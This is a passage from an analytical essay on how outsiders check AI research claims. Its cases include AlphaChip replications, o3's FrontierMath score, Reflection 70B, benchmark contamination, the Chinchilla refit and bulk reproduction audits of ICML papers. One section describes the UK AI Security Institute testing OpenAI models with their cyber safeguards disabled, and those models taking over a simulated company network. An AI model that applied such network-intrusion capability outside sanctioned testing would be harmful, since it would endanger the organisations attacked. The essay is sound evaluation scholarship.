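In September 2023 Nature announced in a note on the paper that its editors were investigating concerns about the performance claims. The journal also retracted a favorable commentary that Kahng had written in 2021, because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. According to Goldie and colleagues, a second round of peer review ended in April 2024, and a Nature editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting." In September 2024 the journal removed its note and published an addendum by the Google team with more detail on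 the method. Google announced the release of the pre-trained weights at the same time, but not of the TPU blocks used to train them.

Nature's decision is evidence against the suggestion that the paper was seriously misleading, but it does not show how AlphaChip compares with other methods on public circuits. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Google's announcement renewed criticism that the company was overstating the benefits.

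The harshest published critique was *The False Dawn* (2023), by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov. He argued that Google had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results, and that two independent evaluations, the "Stronger Baselines" manuscript and the San Diego study, had shown AlphaChip to be worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. The two evaluations are not fully independent of each other, since the San Diego team took its annealing recipe from "Stronger Baselines". Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov had co-written that manuscript without saying so.

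Markov also accused the Google team of selective reporting. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and say he gives no evidence of it. They note that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The publisher of a later version of his article has opened an investigation into the article's disclosures. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer behind "Stronger Baselines," told the company that he suspected fraud. Google fired him in 2022, he sued, and they settled in 2024. A Google investigator stated in a court declaration that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. The other participants have interests too. Kahng helped create RePlAce, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company based on AlphaChip's ideas.

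None of this shows which method produces better layouts. The technical dispute consists of three disagreements, each of which new data could settle.

### Was the attempt faithful?

A failed replication attempt counts as faithful if it includes every step the original authors called essential before the outcome was known. The team should also show that its setup works, and any remaining differences should be too small to explain the failure.

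The 2023 study did not meet the first condition because it left out pre-training. It partly met the second, since Google's engineers trained AlphaChip on the team's version of Ariane and got a similar training curve and final layout. As Goldie and colleagues point out, this confirmed only that the team could train from scratch on one simple circuit. The study was therefore a reasonable test of the code Google had released by then, but a poor test of the full method.

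The updated assessment is much closer. Google's best remaining argument concerns the choice of training blocks. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the company recommends that users pre-train on their own blocks instead of relying on its weights, which come from TPU designs. The San Diego team could not do this properly because it had no large collection of modern blocks. When it pre-trained on five sets of MemPool variants, training failed for the three most varied sets.

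Google could also object that the main comparison used the original program for placing standard cells. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021) had already replaced it with DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends. The San Diego team also tested this combination, but on the reviewers' advice left the results out of the journal paper and put them online. Using the old program is the right way to test the 2021 claim, but it may understate what AlphaChip can do now.

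The two sides even interpret the failed training runs differently. Goldie and colleagues attributed the sudden jumps in error to poor training by the San Diego team. The updated assessment shows that one run succeeded and another failed on the same machine, with the same circuit and random seed, and treats this instability as a flaw in AlphaChip. This is a small example of the experimenters' regress, because each side judges the setup by whether it produced the result they expected.

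Google could settle the question without revealing any TPU design. It could pre-train AlphaChip on any private blocks, lay out the public 7-nanometre circuits, and publish only the positions of the macros. Anyone with the commercial software could then use the San Diego team's public scripts to wire the layouts and measure them. If Google's layouts beat those produced by simulated annealing, the San Diego runs were at fault; otherwise, Google could no longer blame the outsiders' training.

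### Which baseline is fair?

Goldie and colleagues consider RePlAce the fair comparison because it was the leading academic method when they published, and they say that even the weakened 2023 version of AlphaChip beat it. That is true for timing, since AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in three of the four cases where RePlAce produced a layout and tied in the other. But RePlAce had shorter wires in three of the four. Goldie and colleagues also object to comparisons with secret commercial software that came out years after their work and may have borrowed from it.

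The San Diego team replies that Google had used an outdated version of RePlAce, and that the commercial tool existed before the Nature paper. The team ran the tool's 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on the 7-nanometre Ariane and got broadly similar layouts from all three, which is a good answer to the objection about timing. It also dropped Nvidia's program from the main comparison because it was newer than Google's paper.

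Differences in hardware complicate the comparison between AlphaChip and annealing. In 2023, the team gave annealing 320 parallel processes for 12.5 hours, while AlphaChip had 26 collectors and eight GPUs. In the update, annealing had 80 processes and AlphaChip had 256 collectors plus the GPUs, so annealing no longer had more hardware.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare AlphaChip with the tools available in 2020, which would show whether it was an advance then, or with current tools, which is the comparison a company choosing software now needs. A fair test of whether it was an advance in 2020 would use only software released before Google's first preprint in April 2020, set the same time and hardware limits for each method, and let each side tune its own method before seeing the test circuits. AlphaChip's 48 hours of pre-training would have to count toward its limits, perhaps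 divided among all the blocks that benefit from it.

### Does use inside Google count as evidence?

Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. They say the TPU engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts on the usual measures. This is good evidence that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, and it makes it more believable that AlphaChip matches human designers on TPU blocks. The San Diego experiments don't contradict that claim, because none of them used TPU blocks.

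Google's own use of the system is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats other software. Google could reasonably use AlphaChip even if well-tuned annealing worked just as well, since it already had the system and the staff to run it. The published counts also include only layouts that engineers accepted, so they don't show how often engineers rejected one.

The 2020 blind study is more informative because it compared methods on the same blocks, but it did not include the stronger version of annealing. Google could repeat the study on recent TPU blocks, adding that version of annealing and current commercial tools. It could let outside engineers, bound by confidentiality agreements, run the other methods and check the ranking. Google would need the vendors' permission to publish the results for the commercial tools, but not the comparison with annealing.

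## Checking a claim without rebuilding the system

An outside test, which measures the original system instead of a rebuilt one, takes hours or days rather than months. It also checks the system claim directly. With a copy of AlphaZero, for example, outsiders could have rerun its match against Stockfish.

An outside test can't show why a system does well. A high score could come from a new design, better training data or earlier exposure to the answers, and it would look the same in each case.

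### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI introduced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1. It said o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested it within days. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 solved about 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's test.

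The two tests differed in at least three ways:

- **Version.** OpenAI's December figure came from a model it had not yet released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested that version on its own benchmark, said the o3 that customers received was a different model, tuned for use in products.
- **Compute.** Mark Chen of OpenAI had said in December that o3 passed 25% with "aggressive" settings for the computing it used on each problem, according to Dataconomy (2025). Epoch also suspected that OpenAI had a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools or try again.
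- **Problems.** Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 edition of the benchmark. It thought OpenAI might have used the 180 in the November 2024 edition.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the two sets were equally hard and the two versions of the model equally good, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included those 180, the same model would have scored at least 15.5% on it even if it had failed every new problem.

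BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so both figures are probably accurate. But the headline figure was for a more expensive system than the one OpenAI later sold.

Epoch was not a fully independent tester. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, and the public learned of its involvement only on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement, and that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. These ties are a good reason to doubt an Epoch result that flatters OpenAI, but they don't cast doubt on the 10% score, which was bad news for OpenAI.

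### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open model. He said it was a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, downloaded the weights and ran them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. According to VentureBeat, Reflection scored the same as the older Llama 3 and well below Llama 3.1, the model it was supposed to improve on.

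Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the weights, and that HyperWrite's internal version was better. He gave Artificial Analysis access to that version through a private online service. The testers found its performance impressive, "but not to the level of the initial claims."

A test through a private service is weaker evidence than a test of downloaded weights, because the testers see only the answers and have to trust the company about which model produced them. Some users of Reflection received answers that named the model as Anthropic's Claude, and suspected that HyperWrite was passing their questions on to Claude.

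About a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem and said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, who had helped host the model, counted at least four scores that had changed. VentureBeat quotes a Reddit user who noted that Chaudhary had had time to train a new model that fitted his explanation. HyperWrite could have ruled this out by publishing a checksum of the weights (a short code computed from a file) on the day of the announcement. Anyone could then have checked whether the weights in the post-mortem were the ones behind the original claims.

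### Run-to-run variance

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the high-school contest that DeepSeek also used.

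One should expect such swings from so short a test. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30). Averaging ten runs reduces this to less than 3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. More runs can't correct for the possibility that the 30 problems may happen to suit one model better than another.

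Scores also varied for reasons other than the seed. When the team ran the same models on five computing clusters, one model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Models trained to follow instructions also did worse when the testers left out the formatting used in the models' training.

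Testing an open model through a hosting company also tests the host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a comparison in which Artificial Analysis gave the same contest problems to one OpenAI open-weight model through many hosts, 32 times each. The weights were supposed to be identical, but the scores were surprisingly different.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models from recent papers under uniform conditions, with ten runs for each AIME contest. Most of the papers had reported that further reinforcement learning improved an existing model's mathematical ability. The table gives the change from that starting model, in percentage points.

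| Model | Further training | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | Worked solutions from a stronger model | +18.2 | +18.7 |

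The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models that started from DeepSeek's small distilled model, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks. Models that started without such distillation did improve substantially on several tests, so these results don't count against reinforcement learning in general. But a five-point gain from one run of a 30-problem test is almost no evidence that a model has improved.

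### Contamination

LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 contest and nothing on the 2025 one. It started from a model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which came out between the two contests, so the model's original training data could have included the 2024 problems but not the 2025 ones. When training data contains test problems or their answers, which is called contamination, a model can score well by remembering instead of reasoning.

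Besides contamination, tuning could explain LIMR's result. Developers often try many settings and keep those that score best on a familiar benchmark, which can raise the score there without improving the model elsewhere. The 2025 contest was also harder, but that can't be the whole reason, since OpenThinker gained as much on it as on the 2024 contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues call the pattern overfitting, which covers both remembered problems and settings tuned to the test.

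Rerunning a laboratory's benchmark will not expose contamination, because a model trained on the answers will reproduce them. Testers need problems that the developers could not have seen. Testers can keep the questions secret, write new ones after the model is finished, or use questions whose answers nobody has published, as the protein structure prediction contest CASP does.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

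In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM had only 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The team credited this result to a design inspired by the brain, in which one module handles slow planning and another handles fast, detailed computation.

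ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran HRM on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%. Chance alone could account for most of the drop from its earlier score, because 32 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 24% to 42%. ARC Prize adds that the score could have fallen to 10% or less if HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

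So the system claim roughly held up, and an ordinary outside test would have ended there. But Sapient had released its code, so ARC Prize could also retrain HRM with parts changed or removed:

| Change to HRM | Effect on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
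| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the evaluation puzzles' own examples | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The refinement rounds come from an outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in so the model can improve it. Sapient's paper had said little about this loop. ARC Prize found that it mattered most during training. A model trained with refinement scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without it, even with only one pass at the test.

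The experiment with less training data shows that HRM's 41% comes mostly from training on the solved examples included with each evaluation puzzle, and much less from practice on other puzzles. HRM never trains on the final answers to the evaluation puzzles. When solving a puzzle, it doesn't receive the examples, only an identification number that it has learned to associate with the rule, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was not part of its training. The method is legitimate, but the ability it demonstrates is much narrower than the name "reasoning model" suggests.

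A second group reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the planning module and doubled the depth of the remaining module. The simpler network did as well or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept the repeated refinement but used a single network with about 7 million weights. ARC Prize puts its score on ARC-AGI-1 at about 45%.

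### Recovering the data behind Chinchilla

Outsiders can sometimes check a result using only the published paper. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger language model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training text at the same rate. They then applied this result to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. Many laboratories have since used the result to plan their own models.

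DeepMind's team reached the conclusion in three ways. The third was to fit a formula to the models' final loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text. If compute is proportional to N × D, the best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β ÷ (α + β). An exponent of 0.5 means weights and tokens should grow equally fast.

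DeepMind did not publish the data behind the fit, but it published a chart with a dot for each model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, opened the chart's image file and extracted each dot's position and color. The position gave the model's size and compute, and the color gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 models, set aside five with unusually little training text, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

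| | DeepMind's fit | Fit to the recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for the best N | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per weight | About 70 | About 20 |

DeepMind's formula fitted the recovered data poorly and contradicted the paper's own advice. It implied using about 70 training tokens per weight, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, and its other two methods also gave about 20. The paper's range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs.

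One cause was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the last term by about 13% for a typical model. The remaining difference came from the fitting program. After Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, explained that his team had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers made the program stop before it had found the best fit. This also explained the narrow range, because the program had barely moved from its starting values each time the team repeated the fit to estimate the uncertainty.

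The original authors' answer ended the dispute, which is rare in this field. The correction also strengthened the paper's main conclusion, since all three methods now agree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and finds that the advice also holds under other changes to the analysis. The reanalysis could catch a mistake in the fitting, but it would have repeated any mistake in DeepMind's training runs, because all its data came from them.

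### Results that carry their own proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is a program of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. People outside Anthropic can therefore confirm that the theorem holds without rebuilding Claude or even using it.

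A day later, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of the library before Alpöge's proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
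3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Two of the checkers also come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. The communities ran the checkers on an exported file that could not execute any code, so a trick hidden in the program could not have affected the result.

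*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines on November 25, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also used Claude Code for his check. Claude only helped to run the checkers and did not judge the proof, which would have been a concern. Both mathematicians published files that let others repeat the work.

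The checks don't show how much of the proof was Claude's work, because a proof checker gives the same result whether a person or a machine had the main ideas. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach and that Claude moved far ahead of him near the end. Outsiders could test that account against complete records of the conversations. They could also ask Claude to prove the theorem again, but only with a version that had not seen the published proof.

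The same question caused a public dispute in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted for gene editing. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had steered the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. Anthropic responded in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations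 and that its biologists could not read them.

Biologists can study the enzymes without settling this argument. If anything, the Copenhagen team's earlier work makes it more likely that the system is real, but it also makes the discovery weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. The instructions Anthropic gave Claude and the full record of the search would be much better evidence of that than any experiment on the enzymes.

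### Tests by official institutes

Some abilities are hard for ordinary outsiders to test because the developer blocks the model from using them. OpenAI's public models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so if a tester can't get one to break into a network, the model may lack the skill or the safeguards may have stopped it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, can avoid this problem because companies give it special access. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards turned off. The models had to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defenses than the institute's earlier networks and no planted weaknesses.

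GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are good evidence that its true success rate on this network is above 78%.

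The result applies to a test in which no security staff were defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the error alone did not make the task easy. Only a corrected test can show how much the error helped the newer models. The test also doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model this way.

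Other outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because they have neither the network nor a version of the model without safeguards. They have to trust the institute, as readers of DeepMind's chess paper had to trust DeepMind. The institute is more credible than the developer because it doesn't sell the model. But its result still comes from one team. A second institute with the same access would have to repeat the experiment on a different network to show that the result doesn't depend on the first team's setup.

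### AISLE's test of small models

When outsiders can't access a system, they may try to show that other systems can do the same thing. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected partners (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but most researchers could not test it.

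Within two days, the security company AISLE published a test of small, cheap models with downloadable weights on flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models "recovered much of the same analysis." According to The Decoder, all eight models AISLE tested recognized the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

AISLE set a much easier task. Anthropic presented Mythos as able to find such flaws in large programs and work out how to exploit them on its own. AISLE gave its models the faulty function directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Readers objected to this in a Hacker News discussion of AISLE's post (2026). Fort replied that a good system built around a model narrows the search and supplies such hints automatically. That may be true, but the experiment didn't include the narrowing, which is much of the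 work of finding a flaw.

False alarms are a further problem. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted correct detections in all 18 trials with a real flaw and false alarms in 12 of the 18 trials without one. A warning from these models therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.67). If one function in a thousand had a flaw, models with this error rate would flag it and about 666 sound ones.

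AISLE also had a commercial interest in arguing that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because it sells an AI system for finding security flaws, built around widely available models. Fort later promoted the product as a rival to Mythos in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Anthropic had the opposite interest because it was selling Mythos. AISLE's test is good evidence that small models can recognize some serious flaws when pointed to the right code, but very weak evidence that they could have found those flaws the way Mythos did.

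Later evidence came from the flaws, which software makers can confirm without access to any model. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had access to Mythos, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI's count fits Anthropic's claim, but it includes flaws that people found with other tools, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase was due to Mythos.

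## How often attempts to reproduce AI papers succeed

Outsiders spent years checking AlphaGo Zero and AlphaChip because those results were famous. Most AI papers never get such a check. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues for AI research, alone accepted 6,352 papers in 2026 (陈, *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, 2026).

Some researchers have tried to reproduce papers in bulk to learn how often ordinary results hold up. They used to do this by hand, but now they mostly use AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the output. Success rates range from 8% to 100%.

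### Two surveys by hand

Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 papers on subjects that interested him, without looking at the original code. The oldest dated from 1984. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He left out papers by friends and co-workers because he might understand their writing better than a stranger would.

He then recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with success. The strongest was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had the whole algorithm in code. One reading earned a paper "Excellent" and six or more earned it "Low." This measure is partly circular, because someone whose program doesn't work will reread the paper. Success was also associated with whether the paper gave its hyperparameters, how much computing the experiments needed, how theoretical the paper was, and whether the authors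 answered his emails. The links with the number of equations and the number of tables were the weakest of the ten and could be flukes, since testing 26 features at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive.

Papers with public code were not clearly easier to reproduce. Raff never looked at the code, so a release could have predicted success only as a sign that the authors were careful. The year of publication made no difference. He thought this could mean that AI has no reproducibility crisis or that it has had one for decades.

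Raff contrasts his result with a much lower figure, 26%, which Gundersen and a colleague published the year before. They estimated that rate from how complete the documentation was in 400 papers, without trying to reproduce any of them.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22 and did not contact the authors, on the principle that the documentation should be enough. They fully reproduced six papers and partly reproduced five, a rate of 50%. If the eight dropped papers count as failures, the rate is 37%.

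The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers (86%) that came with both code and data, but only five of the 15 (33%) that came with data alone. These groups are small. If shared code made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear by chance about 3% of the time.

The state of the code hardly seemed to matter. Some authors had documented it badly, left parts out or failed to note which version they had used, but none of these problems was associated with failure. That makes sense, because even badly written code specifies details that the text leaves open. However, seven papers are only weak evidence that the state of the code has no effect. Problems with data did more harm. In five cases the dataset the team found online did not match the paper's description, and in four the authors had not explained how they divided their data between training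 and testing.

### ICML 2026, checked by agents

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of the 168 papers that ICML selected for talks that year from 23,918 submissions. SAI's system reads a paper, downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments, and compares the output with the paper claim by claim. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in eight of them. In the median paper, it confirmed 28% to 30% of the claims.

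Many of the failures had mundane causes, such as missing files, incomplete instructions or software that no longer worked. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Other problems were more serious. One paper said its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another contained a table of scores from an AI judge, but the released code included neither the judge nor any script that could have produced the table.

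Some coverage made the results sound worse than they were. A second Chinese article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), counts 58 of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims as impossible to reproduce. It puts a paper in this group if SAI confirmed 40% of its claims or fewer, so a paper with two of five claims confirmed is grouped with a paper with none. The article adds that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud. SAI's scores also count experiments that its system never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Without these, the median rises to between 42% and 50%.

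SAI reviews research as a business, so it benefits if people lose confidence in ordinary peer review. Its co-founder also co-wrote *VERITAS* (Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, 2026), which presents a general-purpose system for replicating papers with coding agents.

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing papers, took a different approach and invited the public to help. Their challenge, which Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) announced for July 15 to August 2, let anyone pick an ICML paper, set an agent to work on it and publish a logbook of what the agent did. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, counts 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks, which covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. An automated judge graded the logbooks:

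- In 51% of the papers, it accepted at least one claim as verified.
- It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.
- In 23% of the papers, at least one claim came out as false or contested.
- For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results.

The challenge uncovered real mistakes, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a program that trained its model toward a different goal from the one in the paper's mathematics, and test scores distorted by filler tokens. Several authors confirmed the volunteers' findings and began corrections. Some of the other supposed refutations turned out to be wrong on review.

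Neither project shows what a typical paper is like, since SAI examined the most admired papers and the volunteers chose their own. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, drew a random sample of 100 empirical papers from NeurIPS, another of the field's largest conferences. Their agent inspected each paper's code without repeating the whole study. It retrieved code for 87 papers but found the code behind every result it traced for only eight of them. Eleven researchers then checked 120 of the problems the agent reported and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. Missing files like those SAI ran into are therefore common in ordinary papers too.

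### Why the rates differ so much

The highest success rate comes from Hans and Bilionis (2026), *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, in which an agent worked only from the materials of the papers it was trying to replicate. A summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, reports that the agent matched all 158 of its targets in twelve runs over four papers.

| Project | Papers attempted | Materials | Standard for success | Papers that met it |
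|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 | Text, without the authors' code | At least 75% of claims, in most cases | 64% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 | Text and data, and code for about a third | At least part of the results | 50% |
| SAI | 105 | The authors' releases | More than 80% of claims | 8% |
| Abid (Hugging Face's challenge) | 2,226 | Whatever was available | Full reproduction | 12% |
| Hans and Bilionis | 4 | The papers' materials | Every target the agent recorded | 100% |

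Much of the spread comes from the last two columns. SAI's rate is 32% if a paper needs more than 40% of its claims confirmed and 8% if it needs more than 80%. The challenge's rate is 51% for one claim and 12% for a whole paper. Papers that make many claims are less likely to meet a strict standard. If a replicator has an independent 80% chance of confirming each of a paper's five claims, it will confirm all five only 33% of the time. Hans and Bilionis' agent divided each paper into targets itself, and the targets varied between runs, so its perfect score depends partly on what it counted as a target.

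Success rates also depend on which papers are chosen. Gundersen's group studied well-known methods from the early 2010s, many of which run on modest hardware. Contest entrants have a reason to pick papers that are quick to test. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who placed second in the Hugging Face challenge, recalculated the results from the public data. By this count, the winner submitted 363 logbooks in 19 days, and the judge marked 91% of the claims in them as verified. ProCreations submitted 352 logbooks, with 83% of the claims marked as verified.

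Raff, who wrote all his own code, did far better than SAI, although one would expect reruns to succeed more often than reimplementations because the code already exists. He could fill gaps with his own judgment and keep trying, whereas SAI was testing whether the released materials worked. Reruns by people can also go badly. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study of eight language-processing papers in which researchers had both the code and the data but reproduced only 25% of the results.

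Many tests in the Hugging Face challenge were much smaller than the originals. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for fully confirming or fully refuting a claim and one point for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale. Participants could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one and still earn both points, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. A toy test can provide little evidence about the original claim. An entry titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* examined a claim about models that can write the parts of an answer in any order. The tester gave five mathematics problems to a small version of Claude, whose writing order users can't change, and reported that the result was "directionally consistent" with the claim.

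According to the commenter, a single automated judge, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook and marked 405 claims as verified in one logbook and false in another. One such claim was that a mathematical result held for a range of values including the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 and found that the result failed. Another participant's agent found that it held at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and attributed its failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each logbook contained evidence for its own, so a verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper. The scoring also encouraged firm verdicts, since an inconclusive result earned nothing.

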